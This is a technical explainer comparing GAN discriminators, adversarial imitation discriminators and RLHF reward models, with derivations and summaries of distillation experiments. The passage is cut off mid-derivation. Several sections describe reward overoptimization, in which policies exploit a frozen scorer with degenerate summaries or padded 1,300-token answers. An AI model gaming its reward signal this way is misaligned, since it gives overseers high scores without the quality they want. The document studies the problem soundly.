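# Where the analogy between reward models and adversarial discriminators breaks down

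## How GAN discriminators, imitation discriminators and reward models are trained

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring the response. Developers use it to train a language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls reward models core to the modern approach.

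*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces samples, typically images, and a discriminator scores each one for how likely it is to be real. The discriminator plays a similar role to a reward model, because training pushes the generator towards samples with higher scores.

Engineers have more than a decade of experience with GANs and know a good deal about how their training fails and what stabilizes it. That experience applies to language models too if a reward model is a kind of discriminator, but if it isn't, the experience can lead engineers to guard against the wrong failure. Whether a reward model is a discriminator depends on the details of three training loops: the GAN, a method for imitating experts that borrows the GAN's discriminator, and learning from human feedback.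 "Scorer" refers to both discriminators and reward models where the difference does not matter.

### Generative adversarial networks

The generator G turns random noise z into a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x and estimates the probability that x came from the training data rather than from G. Training D requires only source labels, which record where each sample came from, so nobody has to look at the samples.

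A single formula governs both networks:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

E stands for an average. The left-hand average is high when D gives real samples values near 1, and the right-hand average is high when D gives generated samples values near 0. Discriminator training raises the sum of the two, and generator training lowers it. Because G appears only in the right-hand average, it can lower the sum only by producing samples that D scores as real.

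One round of training runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of noise, turn it into samples with the generator, and draw a batch of real examples of the same size.
2. Move the discriminator's weights one step uphill on the formula. Do this k times, with fresh batches.
3. Draw new noise and move the generator's weights one step downhill.

Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, the choice that requires the least computation. Training D to completion in every round would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, cause overfitting.

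The generator's step relies on backpropagation. Because both networks are differentiable, the chain rule gives the direction in which each pixel of a generated image would have to change to raise D's output, and from that, how to change the generator's weights. Early in training, the samples are so poor that D classifies them as fake with near certainty, and log(1 − D(G(z))) then provides almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training G to maximize log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same fixed point but much stronger gradients at the start.

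It is possible to work out exactly what the best discriminator looks like. Hold the generator fixed, and write p_data(x) and p_generator(x) for how often x turns up in the data and in the generator's output. At each x, the formula contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_generator(x) log(1 − D(x)). An expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) peaks at y = a/(a + b), so the optimal discriminator is

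$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{generator}}(x)}$$

The optimal discriminator D* gives an image 0.75 if it is three times as common in the data as in the generator's output, and 0.5 if it is equally common in both.

Substituting D* into the formula gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best when it matches the data distribution exactly, and D* then equals 1/2 everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges to this point, but the proof assumes that D reaches its optimum in every round and that each update acts directly on the generator's distribution. They acknowledged that the guarantee does not cover real training, which updates a network's weights instead. They also warned that if G trains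 too long without an update to D, it can map many different noise inputs to the same output.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

In imitation learning, an agent such as a simulated robot learns a task from recordings of an expert. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) studies a strict version of the problem, where the agent receives no reward signal and cannot ask the expert for more examples during training. The simplest approach, behavioral cloning, uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each situation, but small mistakes lead the agent into situations missing from the recordings, where it makes larger mistakes.

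Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, replaces a GAN's real data with expert demonstrations and its generator with a policy. A demonstration is a series of state-action pairs, each recording a situation and what the expert did in it. A policy is a probability distribution over actions for each state. A language model is a policy in the same sense, since it gives a distribution over responses to a prompt. The discriminator takes a state-action pair and estimates whether the expert or the policy produced it, and its output serves as the policy's reward.

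Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, illustrates one training iteration with made-up discriminator scores, where a high score means the behavior looks like the expert's. The expert's behavior scores 0.9 and the policy's 0.3. With the discriminator fixed, the policy trains until its behavior scores 0.7. The discriminator then trains on the expert's recordings and the policy's new behavior while the policy stays fixed, and the new behavior's score drops to 0.5. Santana gives the reward as −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's score. By that formula, the discriminator's update lowers the reward for the same behavior from about 1.20 to about 0.69.

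In the original paper, Ho and Ermon labelled the policy's pairs 1 and the expert's 0, and trained the policy to reduce log D. Santana notes that most modern code uses the opposite convention. The training loop is the same under both, but the reversal can confuse anyone who reads the paper beside the code.

GAIL differs from a GAN in how the discriminator's score is used to train the model. The policy samples its actions at random, and *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) points out that this breaks the differentiable path from discriminator to policy. Ho and Ermon therefore used a policy gradient, a training method that raises the probability of sampled actions in proportion to their score without differentiating through the actions. Each round takes one gradient step on the discriminator, then one policy step with an algorithm called TRPO. TRPO limits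 how far the policy can move in a step, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what cost an expert's behavior minimizes. They proved that inferring a cost and then training a policy on it amounts to matching how often the expert visits each state-action pair. With a particular penalty on the inferred cost, the policy is trained to minimize the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert, the same quantity as in the GAN. A perfect GAIL policy therefore reproduces the expert's distribution of behavior.

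Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. The policy and the discriminator were separate small networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units and random initial weights. On the larger physics simulations, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, humanoid walking, behavioral cloning never exceeded 60%, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of demonstration data tested. On a simple reaching task, cloning did better than GAIL when there were few demonstrations. GAIL also needed a lot of practice in the simulator, about as much as training the expert on the true reward had taken. Ho and Ermon expected that starting the policy from behavioral cloning would make this considerably faster.

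### Learning from human feedback

People can often recognize good behavior that they could not demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used that ability to train agents. People watched pairs of video clips of an agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip, a judgment called a preference label. While the agent practiced and collected reward from a reward model, people compared clips of its recent behavior, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

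*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text. Its policy began as a copy of a pretrained language model, and a penalty kept it from moving too far from the original. The three-step version that became standard appears in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

1. Labelers write good responses to prompts, and the developers fine-tune a pretrained model on these demonstrations. InstructGPT's set held about 13,000 prompts.
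2. Labelers compare responses that models have written, and the developers train a reward model on the comparisons. For InstructGPT this took 33,000 prompts. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs.
3. The fine-tuned model becomes the policy. It writes responses to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy.

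The reward model is itself a language model. Its developers remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in one that outputs a single number. The difficulty is that labelers supply no numbers, only judgments that one response beats another. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, bridges the gap. It supposes that each item i has a hidden strength p_i > 0 and that a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p_i = e^{r_i}, turns this into

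$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores, which the logistic function, written σ, converts into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by 1 point wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 points wins about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the chance of a win.

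Training then picks the scores that make the labelers' actual choices most probable. For a prompt x with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores that response 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13, and the gradient raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the InstructGPT team set it by shifting the scores until the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. Reward models overfit quickly, so the usual practice, according to Lambert, is to train for a single pass through the data.

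The labels are noisy. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

In the last step the policy does not train on the bare score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, gives the full reward as

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from which the policy started. If training makes a response ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the response's score drops by β log 10, or about 2.3β. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence from the reference policy, so the deduction is called the KL penalty. The summarization team used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output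 and to keep its outputs close to those on which the reward model trained.

PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm related to TRPO, uses the score to update the policy's weights. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a policy gradient in its simplest form is ordinary language-model training on the policy's own responses, with each response weighted by its reward.

In the standard pipeline, the reward model's weights are frozen while the policy trains. Christiano and colleagues instead kept training the reward model alongside the policy. Developers can also repeat the last two steps of the pipeline, collecting comparisons on the newest policy, training a new reward model and then training the policy again. The summarization team did roughly this, alternating between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining on everything collected so far. The InstructGPT team did it to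 some extent, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

### Overoptimization

A learned score is only a proxy for the quality people care about. If training against it goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while the quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and name both discriminators and reward models as static learned models that can cause it.

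In the summarization project, the team trained policies against an early reward model with KL penalties of different strengths, then asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Policies that had moved slightly from their starting point wrote better summaries than before. Policies that had moved further wrote worse ones, even though the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. The overoptimized summary of a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and went on to a profane plea for a change of "policy". The summary of a different post, about an employee and a work computer, had the same misspelled "postponees" and a similar plea.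 Both summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the original posts.

To measure the effect without paying for large numbers of human labels, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models. The large model's score of the policies' output first rose and then fell. In the reinforcement-learning runs, this score closely followed the curve d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) say more cautiously, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, that performance can level off or get worse past a certain KL divergence.

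### The three loops side by side

| | GAN | GAIL | Human feedback (standard pipeline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scorer's training compares | Real samples with the generator's samples | The expert's state-action pairs with the policy's | Two responses to the same prompt, usually both written by models |
| Who supplies the label | Nobody; the label records the sample's source | Nobody; the label records the pair's source | Human labelers, who say which response is better |
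| When the scorer changes | Every round, just before the generator's step | Every round, just before the policy's step | Before policy training; frozen during it, with optional retraining between rounds (Christiano and colleagues updated theirs throughout) |
| How the score reaches the trained model | Backpropagation through the discriminator into the generator | Policy gradient (TRPO), with the discriminator's output as reward | Policy gradient (PPO), with the score minus a KL penalty as reward |
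| Where the trained model starts | Random weights | Random weights | A pretrained language model, fine-tuned on demonstrations |

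## The case for treating a reward model as a discriminator

The similarity of the three training loops does not by itself make a reward model a discriminator, but a connection has been proved for one kind of reward. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) showed that a GAN with a slightly modified discriminator performs the same updates as an existing method for inferring a reward from an expert's behavior. Paul Christiano, one of its two lead authors, also led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences.

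### Inferring a cost from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning, the approach behind GAIL, infers a cost rather than a reward. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed. The maximum-entropy version assumes that the expert produces behavior y with probability

$$p_\theta(y) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp(-c_\theta(y))$$

Here c_θ is the cost function, a neural network with weights θ. Each extra unit of cost makes a behavior about 2.7 times less likely, so the expert usually does well but occasionally does badly. Z is the sum of exp(−c_θ(y)) over all possible behaviors, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Finn and colleagues were thinking of a robot's movements, but y can also be a language model's response to a prompt.

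Training picks the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. Writing p for the distribution of the demonstrations, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cost}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[c_\theta(y)] + \log Z$$

The obstacle is Z, because nobody can add up a term for every possible response. An algorithm called guided cost learning estimates it by importance sampling, which means averaging exp(−c_θ(y)) over a manageable number of samples after dividing each term by the probability of drawing that sample. The estimate is good only if the samples include the low-cost behaviors, which contribute most to the sum. Guided cost learning therefore trains a policy q to supply them, with the loss

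$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[c_\theta(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log q(y)]$$

The first term pushes the policy towards low-cost behavior. The second is the negative of the policy's entropy, so minimizing it keeps the behavior varied. The algorithm alternates between updating the cost function and updating the policy, much as a GAN alternates between its two networks.

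### The derivation

Finn and colleagues start from the GAN's side and arrive at guided cost learning.

1. **Put the generator's density into the discriminator.** The optimal discriminator is p(y)/(p(y) + q(y)), where q is now the generator's distribution. The discriminator of an ordinary GAN has to learn this whole expression, because nobody can compute how likely an image generator was to produce a given image. For a language model the calculation is easy: multiply the probabilities of the response's tokens. So q(y) can go into the formula as a known number, which leaves only p(y) to learn.

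2. **Write the data density as exp(−cost)/Z.** This is the maximum-entropy assumption, and it gives

$$D_\theta(y) = \frac{\frac{1}{Z}\exp(-c_\theta(y))}{\frac{1}{Z}\exp(-c_\theta(y)) + q(y)}$$

The result is still an ordinary classifier that applies the logistic function to −c_θ(y) − log Z − log q(y), where the discriminator now learns the number Z along with θ.

3. **Write out the discriminator's loss.** Let μ be an equal mixture of demonstrations and generated samples, and let μ̃(y) be half of exp(−c_θ(y))/Z plus half of q(y), which is the discriminator's current estimate of the mixture's density. The usual GAN loss then becomes, up to a constant,

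$$\log Z + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[c_\theta(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log q(y)] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[\log \tilde\mu(y)]$$

4. **Find the best Z.** Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives

$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\exp(-c_\theta(y))}{\tilde\mu(y)}\right]$$

   This is the importance-sampling estimate from guided cost learning, with the samples drawn from the mixture.

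5. **Differentiate with respect to θ.** Only two terms of the loss contain the cost function, and they give

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\partial_\theta c_\theta(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\frac{1}{Z}\exp(-c_\theta(y))}{\tilde\mu(y)}\,\partial_\theta c_\theta(y)\right]$$

The fraction reweights the mixture so that the second average serves as an average over p_θ. A training step therefore lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of whatever else the current cost function makes likely. Differentiating the maximum-entropy loss gives the same expression, but only if μ̃ is held constant. Finn and colleagues justify this on the grounds that μ̃ only supplies weights for estimating Z in that loss.

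6. **Check the generator.** Goodfellow and colleagues proposed two losses for the generator. Adding them gives the average of log(1 − D) − log D over generated samples. With the modified discriminator, this simplifies to log Z plus the policy loss of guided cost learning. Since Z stays fixed while the generator trains, the two updates are identical.

Suppose experts give answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the policy gives each answer half the time. The optimal discriminator of an ordinary GAN scores A at about 0.62 and B at about 0.29. Once the policy matches the experts, it scores both at 0.5 and no longer ranks A above B. In the modified version, the optimal cost is about 0.22 for A and 1.61 for B both before and after the policy matches the experts, because the discriminator accounts for the policy's probabilities separately. Finn and colleagues expected this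 independence from the generator to make training more stable.

The independence also makes the learned cost more like a reward model, which developers keep and reuse after fitting it. GAIL's discriminator, by contrast, has the ordinary form, so the cost stays implicit and cannot be recovered, as Finn and colleagues observe. The user keeps the policy and discards the discriminator.

The policy's objective in this equivalence also resembles the one used in training from human feedback. If the reward is r = −c, the policy maximizes the average of r(y) − log q(y). This is the KL-penalized reward from the summarization work, with β = 1 and a reference policy that makes every response equally likely.

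A language model's probabilities are easy to compute, so it can be trained directly on the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues argue that this works badly when the model is too small to represent everything in the data. The trained model spreads probability over all the kinds of output in the data and over the gaps between them, which in text can contain nonsensical sentences. A generator trained adversarially tends to reproduce the kinds of output it can manage and leave out the rest, so its output is less diverse. Finn and colleagues suggested language as an application but ran no experiments on it.

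### GANs as actor-critic methods

Actor-critic methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic learns to predict how much reward an action will bring. In some versions, the actor learns only from the gradient of the critic's prediction, as a generator learns only from the gradient of the discriminator's output. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) describes a reinforcement-learning problem in which the two setups are nearly the same.

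The actor sets every pixel of an image. The environment then randomly shows either the actor's image or a real one, and the reward is 1 for a real image and 0 for the actor's. A critic that predicts this reward from the image is estimating the probability that the image is real, as a discriminator does. A few adjustments make the match with a GAN exact. The actor must not see the environment's state, or it could copy the real image. The critic must train on the GAN's classification loss instead of the usual squared error, and the gradients it passes to the actor must be rescaled to match. The actor must also skip its update whenever the environment shows a real image.

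A reward model fits much of the description of a discriminator. It trains on human judgments, which the policy has no direct access to, and the policy learns only from the reward model's predictions.

Pfau and Vinyals use a feature of this construction to explain why GANs are adversarial. In most actor-critic problems the two networks have complementary goals, but in a GAN the environment's random choice determines the reward, so the actor cannot raise it. The critic learns features that distinguish real images, and the actor changes its images to have more of them. Because the true reward hasn't changed, the critic soon learns to give those features less value, and the actor must shift to others. With human feedback, by contrast, a policy that learns to write better summaries does get better judgments from labelers, so an accurate reward model would not lower its scores for those summaries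 once they become common.

Pfau and Vinyals also compared the techniques that the two fields used to stabilize training. In the table, "yes" means that researchers had shown by 2016 that a technique helps, and "no" means that they had not.

| Technique | What it does | GANs | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing learning | Pauses one network when it gets too far ahead of the other | Yes | Yes |
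| Batch normalization | Rescales a network's internal values using batch statistics | Yes | Yes |
| Label smoothing | Replaces labels of 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values, so that gradients do not vanish | Yes | No |
| Historical averaging | Penalizes weights that stray far from their past average | Yes | No |
| Minibatch discrimination | Has the discriminator judge whole batches, which exposes a generator that repeats itself | Yes | No |
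| Replay buffers | Trains the critic partly on old samples | No | Yes |
| Entropy regularization | Rewards the actor for varied behavior | No | Yes |
| Compatibility | Restricts the critic to a form that gives unbiased policy gradients | No | Yes |
| Target networks | Holds fixed a copy of the critic that supplies its own training targets | Not applicable | Yes |

Only two of the nine techniques had worked in both fields. Pfau and Vinyals treated the gaps as ideas to try. Label smoothing, for instance, might help in reinforcement-learning tasks whose rewards are all 0 or 1, and methods that encourage exploration might stop a generator from collapsing onto a few outputs. The one transfer they report trying themselves, a replay buffer for GANs, failed even on simple distributions, so engineers still have to test the techniques that a formal connection suggests.

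### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Unlike the two 2016 papers, *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) trained a language model. It built a GAN from the standard parts of human-feedback training and used it for distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher. Companies often sell access to a model's text but keep its internal probabilities private. The usual method in that case is sequence-level knowledge distillation (SeqKD), which fine-tunes the student on the teacher's responses.

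Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) treats the student as the generator and trains a discriminator to tell the student's responses from the teacher's. The training software uses the student as the policy and the discriminator as the reward model. The discriminator also has a reward model's architecture, since it starts as a copy of the student with an added layer that outputs one number.

1. The student writes eight responses to a prompt, and the discriminator scores each of them.
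2. GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.
3. The discriminator trains on eight pairs, each matching the teacher's response with one of the student's. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with the teacher's response always in the position of the preferred one.

Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and collected its responses to about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M-Clean, a dataset of conversations between users and chatbots. Training ran for three passes over this data, or about 2,400 steps. In the first pass, a warm-up, the student trained on the teacher's responses as in SeqKD, while the discriminator learned to tell the teacher's responses from the student's. In the other two passes, the student and discriminator trained against each other.

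For evaluation, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt and then graded the student's answer and the reference from 1 to 10. The reported score is the student's percentage of the two grades' total, so 50 means the student's answer was graded as highly as GPT-4o's. One test set came from the same source as the training prompts, and three others (Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna) came from other sources.

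| Student | LMSYS: before | LMSYS: SeqKD | LMSYS: GAD | Other three sets: before | Other three sets: SeqKD | Other three sets: GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

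GAD beat SeqKD for every student on every test set. The largest student reached 52.1 on LMSYS, slightly above the teacher's 51.7. On the unfamiliar prompts, SeqKD did little for the Qwen models and made the largest one worse, while GAD improved all five students. Human annotators also preferred GAD's responses. In almost every comparison with SeqKD or the original model, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

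The gains in the automatic scores are small, and two details make them harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best GPT-4o score among those whose responses had an acceptable length. The GAD students also wrote longer answers. On LMSYS, the 14B student's average rose from 322 tokens to 439, against 329 for the teacher and 319 for the SeqKD student. If GPT-4o gives longer answers higher scores, some of the improvement comes from length alone.

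GAD also behaved as Finn and colleagues had predicted for adversarial training. In a toy version, the teacher was a distribution over ten outcomes with several peaks, and the student could represent only one peak. SeqKD spread the student's probability across all ten outcomes, while GAD concentrated it on a peak the student could reach. In the real runs, the SeqKD student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, yet scored lower. Ye and colleagues conclude that the SeqKD student memorizes the teacher's local phrasing, while the GAD student learns the teacher's overall style.

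### Freezing the discriminator

GAD's scorer keeps learning, unlike the one in standard human-feedback training. Ye and colleagues tested how much this matters by running a version with a frozen scorer. They trained a student with SeqKD for one pass, then held it fixed while they trained a discriminator on the student's responses for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and used it as a reward model to train the student further.

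After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the frozen discriminator with responses of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. Ye and colleagues saw no such exploitation with the co-trained discriminator. They describe training as stable for thousands of steps, although only about 1,600 of the 2,400 steps were adversarial.

The best evidence for the analogy is that a frozen discriminator led to overoptimization, as Gao and colleagues' frozen reward models did. Continuing to update the discriminator, as is standard in GANs, prevented it. When the student starts to pad its answers, the padded answers enter the discriminator's next batch as examples of the student's writing, and length stops earning a high score.

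Still, the comparison was a hard test for the frozen scorer. It had been trained only on answers from the teacher and one version of the student, so its training data did not cover 1,300-token answers. The KL penalty was also very weak, with a weight of 0.001. The experiment does not show whether a stronger penalty or a broader training set would also have protected the frozen scorer. Co-training did not remove the tendency towards long answers either, since the GAD students' answers were much longer than the teacher's.

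### Balancing the two networks

GAN engineers try to keep the generator and discriminator evenly matched, since a discriminator that tells real samples from generated ones too easily gives the generator little to learn from. GAD also needed this balance. Ye and colleagues removed each half of its warm-up in turn, using the 7B Qwen student.

| Version | LMSYS | Other three sets |
|---|---|---|
| GAD with full warm-up | 50.8 | 50.0 |
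| Without the student's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| SeqKD alone | 49.2 | 48.3 |

When the student skipped its warm-up, its writing was so unlike the teacher's that the discriminator could easily separate the two, and Ye and colleagues attribute the lower score to this. When the discriminator skipped its warm-up, it began scoring the student before it had learned anything useful about the difference, and the student scored slightly below plain SeqKD.

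Pairing the 3B student with a larger, 7B discriminator lowered its LMSYS score from 48.9 to 47.8, and pairing the 7B student with a 14B discriminator lowered that student's score from 50.8 to 50.5. Ye and colleagues take this as another sign that balance between the student and discriminator matters, though the second drop is small.

GAD's discriminator worked better with the Bradley-Terry loss, which developers use to train reward models, than with cross-entropy, the usual GAN loss. With the 3B student, Bradley-Terry gave 48.9 on LMSYS and 47.9 on the other sets. Cross-entropy, which classifies each response separately as the teacher's or the student's, gave 47.9 and 46.4. SeqKD scored 47.5 and 46.2, so most of GAD's advantage over it disappeared with cross-entropy. One plausible reason is that the Bradley-Terry loss compares two responses to the same prompt, so the discriminator does not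 have to learn what score level suits each prompt.

### How well GAD's results hold up

Two other groups have since rerun GAD as a baseline for their own methods. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues at Meta (2026) used the GPT-5-Chat responses that the Microsoft team had released and graded the students with three judge models. For the 7B Qwen student, averaged over four test sets, GAD led SeqKD by 48.7 to 48.2 under one judge, 42.6 to 42.5 under another and 45.1 to 43.2 under the third. In the original paper, the lead for the same student averaged about 1.7 points. GAD did better with the Llama-3.1-8B student, leading by 1.1 to 2.4 points. GAD had the higher average in all six comparisons, so the direction of the result seems solid, but the size of the lead depends a lot on the judge.

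Ma and colleagues also tracked how accurately the co-trained discriminator distinguished the student's newest responses from the teacher's. In one run of 748 updates, its accuracy fell below chance six times, with a low of 41%. Keeping old samples in its training data reduced the number of dips below chance to one. So a run can avoid runaway responses even when the scorer's accuracy is at times below chance.

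Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested smaller students in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, GAD scored higher than SeqKD on LMSYS for three of the four students. For the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, GAD scored 42.57 and SeqKD scored 43.04.

Cui and colleagues also found a mismatch between how GAD's discriminator is trained and how its scores are used. The discriminator is trained to score the teacher's response above the student's, but GRPO uses only the differences in score among the student's eight responses. The discriminator's loss doesn't reward getting those differences right, and it even penalizes having any. Suppose the teacher's response scores 2 and two student responses average 0. If both score exactly 0, the loss is about 0.13. If they score 1 and −1, it rises to about 0.18. Cui and colleagues proved that, for a given average,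 the loss is lowest when all the student's responses have the same score.

The effect showed up in real training. Throughout the run, for about 8.5% of prompts, the spread of scores within the group of eight responses was less than 15% of the spread across all responses at that step. GRPO divides by the spread within the group, so when the scores are nearly equal, it magnifies any noise in them. Cui and colleagues added a penalty for such groups to the discriminator's training and stretched the larger gaps between scores before the student's update. These changes raised the 3B Qwen student's LMSYS score from 48.44 to 50.19.

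A reward model trained on human comparisons has less of this problem, because many of its training pairs contain two responses from models, which trains it to rank a model's own responses against each other.

### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Both the proof and the experiment require demonstrations. The derivation by Finn and colleagues starts with a discriminator whose task is to separate the policy from p, the distribution of expert behavior. At the optimum, the learned cost equals −log p(y) plus a constant, so the reward measures how often experts produce a response. In the example above, answer B has a cost 1.39 higher than answer A because experts give it a quarter as often. The cost would be the same whether B was a worse answer or merely a less common one.

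GAD's training pairs have the same format as human comparisons, but the teacher's response is always labeled as preferred because the teacher wrote it, without anyone judging the two responses. If the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, makes a factual error and the student gets the fact right, the discriminator is still trained to score the teacher's response higher.

The standard reward model is trained on human choices between two responses. Often the same model wrote both, so their source labels would be identical. The reward model's loss contains no expert distribution to take the place of p, so the derivation cannot begin. GAD cannot fill this gap because it never trained on human comparisons.

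## The case that human preference labels make it a different object

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman argued that people assisted by AI systems with short-term goals could compete with AI systems that plan far ahead. In the LessWrong comments on the post, Barak described a software company that trains one AI system to write code and another to find bugs in it. He wrote that systems trained jointly, as in a GAN, could collapse into an undesirable equilibrium, but that this was well understood. A commenter replied that it was not that well understood even in GANs. Barak explained that he meant only that people know the problem exists, not that they know how to solve it.

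The pseudonymous writer Gwern then asked for evidence that the problem persists in very large GANs. Barak answered more generally that when developers train one model to judge another's outputs well and train the other to satisfy it, the two can settle into an equilibrium where both have diverged from good outputs. He gave overoptimization in InstructGPT as an example.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the reward model trained only on samples from the original policy, whereas GAN discriminators constantly train on new data. One of the paper's three authors disagreed with the comparison to GANs, partly for this reason. Collecting new labels in rounds would be closer to a GAN, and the author expected it to reduce overoptimization. Mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output, seemed to the author largely unrelated to overoptimization.

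The reply is right about Barak's example, because a frozen reward model cannot drift. But developers can change a training schedule. If the schedule were the only difference, anyone who retrained a reward model after every policy update would have built a GAN. Christiano and colleagues came fairly close to this in 2017, when they kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained. Their reward model still differed from a discriminator in its labels, and that difference changes what the scorer learns even when the schedules are identical.

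### What a perfect scorer learns from each kind of label

Suppose a discriminator and a reward model have the same architecture, train with the same Bradley-Terry loss and fit their labels perfectly. Take two responses to one prompt, A and B, and consider the training pairs that contain both. If A wins a fraction f of them, the average loss on those pairs is

$$-f \log \sigma(d) - (1 - f)\log \sigma(-d)$$

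where d is A's score minus B's. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = f, which means d = log(f/(1 − f)). A response that wins three times as often as it loses should therefore lead by log 3, or about 1.10. This is true for both kinds of label, but different things determine f.

With source labels, each pair contains one demonstration and one response from the policy, and the demonstration always counts as the winner. Write p for the distribution of the demonstrations and q for the policy. A wins when the demonstration is A and the policy's response is B, which happens with probability p(A)q(B). B wins with probability p(B)q(A). The best gap is therefore

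$$\log \frac{p(A)\,q(B)}{p(B)\,q(A)} = \log \frac{p(A)}{q(A)} - \log \frac{p(B)}{q(B)}$$

The same formula holds for every pair of responses, so a single score satisfies them all:

$$r^*_{\text{source}}(y) = \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} + \text{constant}$$

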